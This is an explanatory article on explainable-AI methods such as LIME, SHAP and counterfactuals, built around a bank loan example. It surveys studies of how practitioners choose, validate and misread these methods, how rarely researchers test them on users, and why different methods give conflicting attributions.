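# Choosing and testing AI explanation methods, and whether explanations earn the trust of non-experts

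## What are explanation methods, and what are they meant to do?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on techniques for showing people how or why an AI system produced an output. Early AI systems followed explicit rules, so a trace of the rules used could serve as an explanation, though often not a very good one. A machine learning program builds its own internal representation from data, which may contain millions of numbers, and even its developers cannot tell by inspecting it why the program gave one answer rather than another. Researchers call such a program, or model, a black box. An explanation method is a procedure for explaining a model or one of its outputs.

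A bank might screen loan applications with a model trained on its past borrowers. The model estimates the probability that each applicant will repay, and the bank refuses those below some threshold. If it refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, four people may want to know why. The developer who built the model wonders whether it has learned a meaningless pattern from the data. The bank's auditor has to establish whether it treats applicants lawfully. The loan officer sees the model's recommendation and can override it, and the applicant still wants the loan.

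### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

The bank could have avoided part of the problem by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly. One example is a scorecard that adds points for income, subtracts points for each missed payment, and approves applications above a fixed total. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, classes decision trees and regression models as interpretable. Such a model is its own explanation, because anyone can trace a refused application through it to find the reason. But a model's size matters more than its type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a weighted sum when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even if they can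 see every weight.

Post hoc explanations are computed for models that were not built to be readable. Usually separate software produces them, and often it only needs to run the model on chosen inputs and collect the outputs, without access to the model's internals. This is convenient for a bank that already has a system in place. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, note that switching to a readable model may be costly for people who already have a high-performing one running. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call any explanation of a prediction a model in its own right. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex one has to be explained with a simpler approximation.

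Researchers disagree about whether the bank would lose accuracy by choosing the scorecard. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an inherent tension in which the best-performing techniques are often the least explainable, and illustrate it with a graph they label notional. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position Phillips and colleagues summarise, denies that this trade-off is general. She holds that high-stakes decisions should avoid black boxes unless someone can show that no interpretable model is as accurate. Her case looks strongest for something like a loan model, whose input is a modest table of financial facts. It has less force for large language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, concede in *Position* that nobody knows an interpretable design for these models, so post hoc methods are often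 the only option.

### What the main methods return

The most familiar post hoc methods are feature attributions, which score each input for its part in the output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, generates many variants of the refused application with some details removed. It runs the bank's model on each variant, then fits a simple weighted sum of a limited number of inputs to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the real application. The loan officer gets a short list in which low income and two missed payments count against the applicant and eight years in the same job counts in favour. The list describes the model's behaviour only for applications similar to this one, so an input that matters greatly here may matter little across the bank's customers as a whole, and vice versa.

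SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, returns a similar list, but its entries must add up to a fixed total. It starts from the model's average prediction, before considering anything about the applicant, and divides the difference between that and the actual prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average probability of repayment is 70% and this applicant's is 40%. SHAP might attribute a 20-point drop to income, a 15-point drop to missed payments and a 5-point rise to the steady job, which together make up the 30-point difference. The share attributed to income can depend on whether missed payments have already been included in the calculation, so SHAP averages over every possible order of adding the inputs.

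For images, attribution produces a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel mattered. A loan file is mostly a table, but if the bank's system also read scanned payslips, a map could highlight the part of the scan that mattered most to its decision. Kim and colleagues object that each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about a whole class of pictures has to go through them by hand. They also object that users can't control which ideas the maps pick up.

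A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, without giving scores. The standard example is a refused loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. Everything else stays fixed, and ideally the change is as small as possible. But the smallest change may be no use to the person, because some circumstances are easier to change than others, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals. They also allow combined changes, such as a new income together with the new career that would produce it.

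A counterfactual statement describes the model and need not reflect any cause in the world. They give the example of somebody who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. If a lending model had learned that prejudice, "you would have got the loan had you been born in January" would be a correct counterfactual.

Explanations can also point to training examples. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird that a system labels a cardinal because it resembles the cardinals in the training set. The loan officer might see three past borrowers with files similar to the applicant's, two of whom defaulted. A related technique, data attribution, looks for the past records that influenced the output. These may be different records, because a record can closely resemble the applicant's without having had much effect on what the model learned.

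Concept-based explanations describe a model's behavior using ideas that people supply. In TCAV, a method from Kim and colleagues, the user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. An auditor who suspected that the model penalized people with irregular earnings could gather applications from seasonal and freelance workers, add a random batch for contrast, and find the direction in a neural network's internal activity that separates the two groups. TCAV then calculates, for each application in the refused class, whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for refusal. It returns the fraction for which it would, which gives the auditor one number for the whole class. Even a random collection of examples yields a direction, so the procedure repeats the search for a direction, typically 500 times, and discards concepts whose scores are not consistent across runs.

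Finally, a language model may write the explanation as text, in one of two ways. It may put the results of other explanation methods into words. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes software agents that run such methods and turn the technical results into plain narrative for a given reader. A letter to the applicant that paraphrases SHAP scores would be of this kind, and it can be no more accurate than the scores. Alternatively, the language model may assess the application itself and write out reasons for its own assessment, either along the way (a "chain of thought") or afterwards. The text is fluent in both cases, and the reader cannot tell from it whether the explanation is based on a separate calculation.

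### What people want explanations for

The developer wants to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis very well, but only because of how the data had been assembled, so the pattern would not hold for new patients. A bank's model could learn a similar false pattern if the bank had filed its problem loans under a separate number series. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. To find such faults, the developer needs the full list of features the model relies on, including those that make no sense.

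The auditor, by contrast, needs an account of the model across many decisions. One applicant's list reveals little about whether the bank refuses people on illegal grounds. A counterfactual about income reveals even less, since the model may depend on something illegitimate as well as income.

Wachter and colleagues name three aims of explanations for the applicant: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. If the bank has an income of £30,000 on file but the payslip shows £38,000, the applicant can contest the refusal once they know which figure the bank used. A refusal that was decided by age might also give the applicant strong grounds to complain, but it wouldn't help them get a better result next time, because they can't change their age.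 The bank has reasons to limit what it explains, since detailed explanations can reveal trade secrets or teach applicants to game the model. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations taken together may also expose information that a single one does not.

That leaves the loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. According to Paterakis and colleagues, engineers tend to hand over a ranked list of influential inputs and believe that they have given a transparent rationale. But the list doesn't answer the questions asked by the people who must act on it: why one input outranks another, how the prediction would shift under some feasible change, and whether they can rely on the data in all conditions.

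One method is unlikely to serve all four people well, yet practitioners bring several aims to the same tools. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 20 named understanding patterns in the data as a goal, 20 enhancing trust, 18 debugging, and only 3 compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and respondents could choose more than one goal. Still, enhancing trust tied for the top of the list, which is odd because finding a fault in a model is usually a reason to trust it less.

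### How trust became a goal

Trust owes much of its standing as a goal to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (August 2016), DARPA asked for techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Ribeiro and colleagues, whom the call cites, had put trust in their paper's title some months earlier, but DARPA made trust through explanation the stated objective of a large programme. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA had in mind a user who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. In the loan case, this user is the loan officer.

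DARPA asked for explanations that help people trust AI appropriately, which doesn't always mean trusting it more. Gunning and Aha list questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it. They treat satisfaction with an explanation, the user's mental picture of the system, performance on the task and appropriate trust as separate things to measure. DARPA's call also describes measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right. Lundberg and Lee were less careful. They open their paper by stating that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", but they give no citation for this claim about human behaviour, which could be false.

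### Words that are easy to confuse

An explanation can be false and still seem right, so it helps to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does, while plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a person. Suppose the loan officer reads that the model refused the applicant because of low income, and accepts this as a sensible reason. If the model actually relied on postcode, the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Had the screen shown "postcode" instead, the officer might have dismissed the explanation as a glitch, even though it was faithful and worth acting on.

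NIST's principles make a related distinction between explanations that are "meaningful" to their audience and explanations that are accurate about the system. They treat both as separate from whether the decision itself was correct. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation can also be correct but too coarse to give any insight, so faithfulness alone is not enough. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than rival methods did. This is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model works the way people expect, which the classifier that relied on "Posting" did not.

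Trust is a person's attitude that the system will serve them well when something is at stake. User confidence is how sure the person is that a particular answer or decision is correct. It differs from model confidence, which is the probability the system may attach to its own answer. A loan officer can have low trust in a system but high user confidence in today's refusal, because the file contains a recent bankruptcy.

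Reliance is what a person does with the advice. Another officer distrusts the system just as much but follows it every time, because to override it he must fill in a form and talk to the branch manager. His distrust would show up in a questionnaire but not in the bank's logs, which would record only that he followed the advice. The literature uses these terms loosely. When Ribeiro and colleagues write about trusting a prediction, they mean trusting it enough to act on it, which is close to reliance.

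DARPA's "appropriate" trust corresponds to what researchers call calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. If the bank's model is good on salaried applicants and poor on the self-employed, an officer with calibrated trust relies on it for the salaried applicants and checks the self-employed ones by hand. An explanation that made the officer trust the model more for every applicant would help somewhat with the salaried ones, but it would do some harm with the self-employed by leading the officer to follow the model's wrong advice, which is called overreliance.

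### Who counts as a non-expert

A full non-expert has no training in either machine learning or the subject of the decision. The loan applicant usually fits this description, while the loan officer knows lending but not machine learning. Researchers do not always specify which kind of non-expert they mean. Paterakis and colleagues sort users only by their competence in AI, which puts clinicians and energy traders among the less technical users.

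The difference matters because explanations often work by letting people apply what they already know. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world, and they say prior knowledge made the worse classifier easy to spot in their example. Almost anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but far fewer people know whether the number of open credit accounts should count against a loan applicant. An applicant who is told that it did may not know enough to judge whether it should have.

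This raises two questions. The first is how much usable advice exists for developers and auditors who have to choose an explanation method, set it up and check that it is faithful, and why there is not more. The second is whether explanations increase non-experts' trust, help them tell right advice from wrong, or only make them more confident.

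## How do people choose and check explanation methods today?

A developer adding explanations to the bank's loan model could use LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual tool or any of several dozen others. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose survey supplied the list of goals above, also asked their 34 respondents how they had chosen a method. Eighteen (52.9%) said they picked theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 (47.1%) because it was popular. Only 10 (29.4%) said that rigorous research and testing backed it.

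These reasons make some sense, because other users have already found many of the bugs in a popular software package, and a developer with a deadline can't read the literature on every alternative. But popularity is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since the people who made it popular may have chosen it for the same reasons.

Eight respondents (23.5%) said they had not known which method to choose, and nine (26.5%) said they had not known how to set its parameters. With LIME, for example, the user has to decide how quickly a variant's weight should fall as it becomes less like the real application. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation this setting should control. If changing it also changes the applicant's list of reasons, the developer has no rule for deciding which list to show.

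The 34 people reported 40 distinct methods, and the 24 who used feature attribution reported 16 different techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may be legitimate, because tasks differ and a hospital might want something different from a bank. Still, it seems unlikely that 24 projects needed 16 kinds of attribution.

The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share who did not know which method to choose could be anywhere between about 12% and 40%. Twenty-four of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the results are more informative about researchers than about banks. They may also make the situation look better than it is, because people who study explanation methods presumably know more of them than typical developers do. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected the data for a position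 paper, to support a case they were already making. They published the full answers, including those from nine more respondents whom they left out of the main figures because they had used only interpretable models.

### How practitioners check an explanation

More people had trouble with the next step, with 15 of the 34 (44.1%) saying they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks suited to their field, 12 had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three weren't sure whether they were correct.

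People most commonly check an explanation by judging whether it seems plausible. A lending expert doing this would have accepted the explanation based on income, even though the model had used postcode. The five who trusted their own expectations made the same mistake more openly.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations, not all of which used explanation methods yet. They found that organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the implicit ground truth. One organisation explained credit risk models for financial institutions. Before a model went live, the institutions' risk analysts reviewed its SHAP-style scores to check that the model used the same features a human would. The organisation had also tried LIME, but found that its explanations were unexpected and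 did not fit human intuition.

Intuition is useful for noticing faults in a model but risky for choosing between explanation methods. When an explanation looks odd, either the method or the model may be at fault, so a developer who switches to a method with more sensible output may be discarding evidence of a real problem. In this case the method may well have been at fault, since Bhatt and colleagues cite work showing that LIME's results can vary with the random variants it generates.

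Bhatt and colleagues also list a loan repayment model whose attributions went to loan officers. The organisation judged these by completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction being explained. SHAP scores always do, so if the scores came from SHAP, the organisation could not have learned much from this check about whether the explanations were accurate, let alone useful.

An insurer in the same study did better. It wanted to use a data attribution technique to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The technique was too slow to run for each customer, and when the insurer let it finish, it kept returning a few very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium but weren't similar to other customers. The insurer could see this from its own results, without a theory of what makes a good explanation.

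Applicants and drivers seldom saw these explanations. Bhatt and colleagues found that the main users were machine learning engineers, who wanted to debug their models. Domain experts such as loan officers came second. The organisations didn't share explanations with the public because the explanations often conflicted with expert opinion, took too long to compute or might leak private data. Many organisations had never decided why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior managers had pushed for explainability, which sometimes became a formality.

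### What happened when researchers watched

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the engineers could use the tools they had. The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company altered US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five got the SHAP software package. The other six got a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input and lets the user look at every curve.

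The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. One participant saw the spike, said they were "not sure why", and concluded that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and many of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents had picked their tools for the same reason.

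A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience used the same data and tools, but about half of the participants saw doctored charts. Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the labels so that the least influential inputs appeared most important, and vice versa. People who saw these charts were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real ones, though they had less confidence in the model itself. Few in either group voiced suspicion, and only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for readiness to deploy. People with the GAM read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP.

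None of this shows that the data scientists would have done better without a tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model than those without them. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a neat chart may lead them to settle sooner.

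There is little newer evidence from inside companies. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) is an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems. It still relies on the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues and the 2020 experiments to describe how engineers use these tools, and it calls research on its own field sparse.

### How often researchers test their methods on people

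Most research papers on explainability propose a new method, but few include a study with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from six conferences held between 2023 and 2025 by NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main venues for machine learning. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what they meant by interpretability or explainability. 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, which doesn't require human participants.

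The papers also had different interests from the practitioners. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, which 71% of the survey respondents used.

To check the language model's reading of the papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%), but with so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The checks also averaged barely one for each of the 20 questions, so it is unclear how well the model recognised user studies in particular. If it was wrong about these in 12% of papers, the real share of papers with user studies could be anywhere from almost nothing to 23%. Errors of that size would still leave the 77% for new methods a large majority. The model also recorded only what each paper claimed, so a poor user study counted as much as a good one.

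The same procedure gave somewhat higher figures for two other conferences. Of the relevant papers from 2025, 19% included user studies at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% did at ACL, a conference on language processing.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reached a far lower number in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts containing "XAI" or a word like "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people read each of the 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method on people.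 Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The count of 128 is almost certainly too low. The second search did not include the word "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned a user study with 60 participants would not have counted unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The search would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) gathered 124 papers with user studies of explanations just in recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. They used their own inclusion rules, but it seems unlikely that one part of the field has nearly as many user studies as Suh and colleagues found in all of it.

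The count of 18,254 papers is probably too high. It includes any paper with the right words in its abstract, so a chemist who used SHAP to see which properties of a molecule mattered would count as having failed to test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such papers don't need this test, but they think there are few of them.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human evaluations, the share would rise only to 7%. Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues put the share at 11%, and an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. "Under 1%" is therefore best treated as a floor. Between a tenth and a fifth looks more realistic for the main AI conferences, and nobody has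 a reliable figure for the literature as a whole.

A less well-known figure from the same study is more reliable. Of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts used phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", 109 did not test their explanations on anyone. Some only compared their output with labels that people had supplied earlier, and others argued that their design was inherently explainable and needed no test. Some of the tests in the other 128 papers were weak, and 13 of those papers did not report how many people took part.

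### Medicine and recommender systems

Many studies that use AI explanations in cancer imaging don't report validating them, even though a mistake could cost a life. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 publications from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to scans such as mammograms and MRI images. Of these, 193 (52%) reported some kind of validation of the explanations and 178 reported none. Among those that reported validation, 104 relied on the opinions of clinicians or other users, and another 74 mixed several approaches, usually clinicians' opinions with something else.

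So doctors see explanations more often than the conference figures suggest. But Fotopoulos and colleagues describe most of these evaluations as checks on whether an explanation agreed with the doctors' own reasoning, which is the same test the risk analysts used. A heatmap can pass this test by highlighting the tumour even if the model's decision depended on something else. Only 10 publications relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measured how good the model's predictions were rather than the quality of the explanation. Researchers reported validation in 77% of mammography studies but only 43% of MRI studies.

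*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (CSET, 2025), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed research on explainable recommender systems and separated evaluations of correctness from evaluations of effectiveness. A test of correctness checks whether the researchers built the system to their own specification. In the bank, this could mean checking that the loan officer's screen displays the three inputs with the highest scores. A test of effectiveness checks whether the system does its job in the real world, for instance whether loan officers who see those three inputs catch more of the model's mistakes.

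The bank needs both, because a system can meet its designers' specifications exactly and still be useless to the loan officer. CSET found that papers strongly favoured tests of correctness. It warns that this finding may not apply to other areas of research, but the conference papers show a similar pattern, as 56% claim a test of faithfulness and 11% claim a user study.

### Why there are more methods than tests

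Researchers can try out a new method by running software on public data. User studies are slower and more expensive, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that this is why machine learning researchers avoid them. Kaur and colleagues, who have run several, say the team must understand the mathematics of the models, research on human-computer interaction, and how engineers really work. They also say the task must be realistic but last no more than about an hour. Participants are also hard to find. Students are a poor substitute when the intended user is a pilot or a doctor, and Suh and colleagues found a number of papers that reported tests on only two or three experts.

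User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include in their count. A machine learning researcher can therefore publish a method and leave user testing to researchers in that field, who may never do it. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which suggests they don't think reviewers do so now.

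This account of the incentives is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies asked researchers why they skipped a user study. Some may just think they don't need one. Suh and colleagues found papers that treated an explanation as obviously clear because it was short or written in plain language.

Practitioners also have an incentive to choose easy methods. If senior managers want an explanation feature mainly so that they can say the product has one, the easiest method will satisfy them. In cancer imaging, 82% of publications relied on post hoc methods, which Fotopoulos and colleagues attribute largely to how easy these methods are to implement and how many kinds of model they fit.

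Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a five-point checklist for papers on explanation methods. Researchers should define precisely what their explanations are for and who will use them. Their claims should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong. They should test faithfulness, and a convincing picture doesn't count as a test. They should name a concrete use, for which "helps trust" is too vague. Finally, they should try the method in that use with real people, or with a substitute validated for the task. No single paper may manage all five, but Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work that meets each of them. The bank's developer could use the list to decide which papers to ignore, but not to choose between the remaining methods.

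### Does the gap matter?

Most of the 34 survey respondents said their explanation method had helped with their goals. Fifteen said it had helped significantly and 11 moderately, while only one said it hadn't helped at all. Since over three quarters reported at least moderate help, the missing tests may matter little in practice.

That is a fair point about debugging. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault only has to show her where to look, because she can confirm the fault by other means. Once LIME had highlighted the word "Posting", anyone could count how often it occurred in each class. A user who found three real bugs this way can reasonably call the method helpful, even if no one has proved it faithful.

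The argument is much weaker for the 20 respondents who wanted to enhance trust. If a loan officer trusts the model more after reading its explanations, the bank still doesn't know whether he should. The respondents were also volunteers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. And users can be wrong about how much they have understood, like the data scientists who felt confident but missed more than half of the problems. Those data scientists had only a short session with someone else's model, though. A developer who has worked on the same loan model for a year might notice immediately that something odd happens at age 38.

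Another defence is that useful methods often come before the theory that explains them. Deep learning engineers, for example, found designs that worked long before anyone could say why. On this view, researchers should keep inventing explanation methods, and standards will emerge from whatever succeeds. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject the comparison. Deep learning researchers could measure how often a model was right, so they could tell which designs were better without a theory. Explanation methods have no agreed measure like this, and existing tests of faithfulness can give contradictory results.

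Their answer fits their survey, in which 24 users of feature attribution named 16 techniques. LIME and SHAP date from 2016 and 2017, so if trial and error were going to produce a consensus, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now.

But better definitions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. SHAP has an exact mathematical definition, and trained data scientists still misread its charts. Moshkovitz and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they call for foundations that include evaluation as well as theory, without asking anyone to stop developing methods. They suggest checking automatic measures against how well people perform a particular task. For example, the bank could use a faithfulness score to choose between explanation methods once someone had shown that loan officers make fewer mistakes with higher-scoring methods.

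## Why is there no single best method to recommend?

Even a careful reader of the research could not tell the bank which method is best, because several methods can give different answers that are all correct. A very small loan model is enough to show this.

### One loan, three sets of scores

Suppose the bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't). It outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. This applicant has both, so the output is 1. How much did the income and the guarantor each contribute?

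Occlusion, one of the simplest attribution methods, removes one input and records how much the output changes. Most models can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with a value from some reference case. Let *N* be the set of all inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the inputs in a group *S* keep the applicant's values and all the others take reference values. The occlusion score of input *i* is

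$$\text{occlusion}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose the reference is an applicant with a low income and no guarantor. If the software replaces our applicant's high income with the reference's low one, she still has her guarantor and the model still approves her, so income scores 1 − 1 = 0. The guarantor also scores 0, because without one she still has her high income.

The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For an input *i* out of *n*, it is

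$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs there are two orderings. Income raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first, but adds nothing if it comes second, because the guarantor has already secured the loan. Income's average contribution is 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for the guarantor.

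If we change only the reference, to a low-income applicant who has a guarantor, both Shapley values are 0. The model approves that person too, so the output is 1 at every step.

Each set of scores is a correct answer to a different question. The occlusion scores show that the applicant would still have got the loan if she had lost either advantage alone. The two scores of one half split the credit for the difference between her and an applicant with neither advantage, whom the bank would refuse. The Shapley values of zero mean that the model treats her the same as a person with a guarantor and a low income. A loan officer who took any of these zeros to mean that income and guarantors don't matter would be misreading an accurate score, since the bank would refuse her if she lost both.

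### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable, because LIME returns the weights of a fitted linear model while SHAP returns each input's share of a total. Instead, they checked whether two explanations had the same inputs at the top, in the same order and with the same signs. One participant recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

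Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that hold the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the lists order a chosen set of inputs, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order. If LIME's top three inputs are income, missed payments and job tenure, and SHAP's are income, job tenure and postcode, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is one third.

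The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which covers defendants' risk of reoffending and has only seven inputs. The methods agreed most on COMPAS about which inputs belonged in the top five, but this means little, because any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

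On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, both scored whole patches of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The rankings from two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

To find out how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the two methods, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. In about a third of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and in another third they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Some said LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tables.

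Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them chose by a personal rule, such as ease of implementation, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and only two tried to measure which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 people in a group of only 14.

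### Why the methods differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of these disagreements. They show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, all fit a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case. In symbols, the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

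where *f* is the model, *x*₀ is the application, *ξ* is a random change to it, and *ℓ* is the error that a simple model *g* makes about the changed application. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average error. What differs between methods is the neighbourhood *Z* from which the changes come, and the way of measuring error.

LIME and KernelSHAP both switch whole inputs on and off, but they weight the resulting combinations differently. Occlusion switches one input at a time. SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to every input. As these amounts shrink towards zero, its result approaches the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output as an input changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together towards a reference point and averages the slopes along the way.

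The choice of neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Suppose the model refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, and the applicant earns £30,000. If a method varies her income by £1,000 in either direction, the output never changes, so income scores zero. If it varies her income by £20,000, the output does change, and income is rated as decisive.

Han and colleagues generalise this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any weighted sum could achieve across all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. If the model is itself a weighted sum, *d* is zero and the theorem sets no limit on how accurate the explanation can be.

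The proof takes an input that the explanation gets wrong and constructs a neighbourhood containing it. The bank might not care about that neighbourhood if, for instance, it consists of applicants who earn £10 million. So the theorem doesn't show that every explanation fails somewhere important. But it means that nobody can call an explanation the best without first choosing a neighbourhood.

The same choice affects tests of the methods. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data about countries, then altered the inputs that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks inputs well, altering these should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers replaced the inputs with zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise instead.

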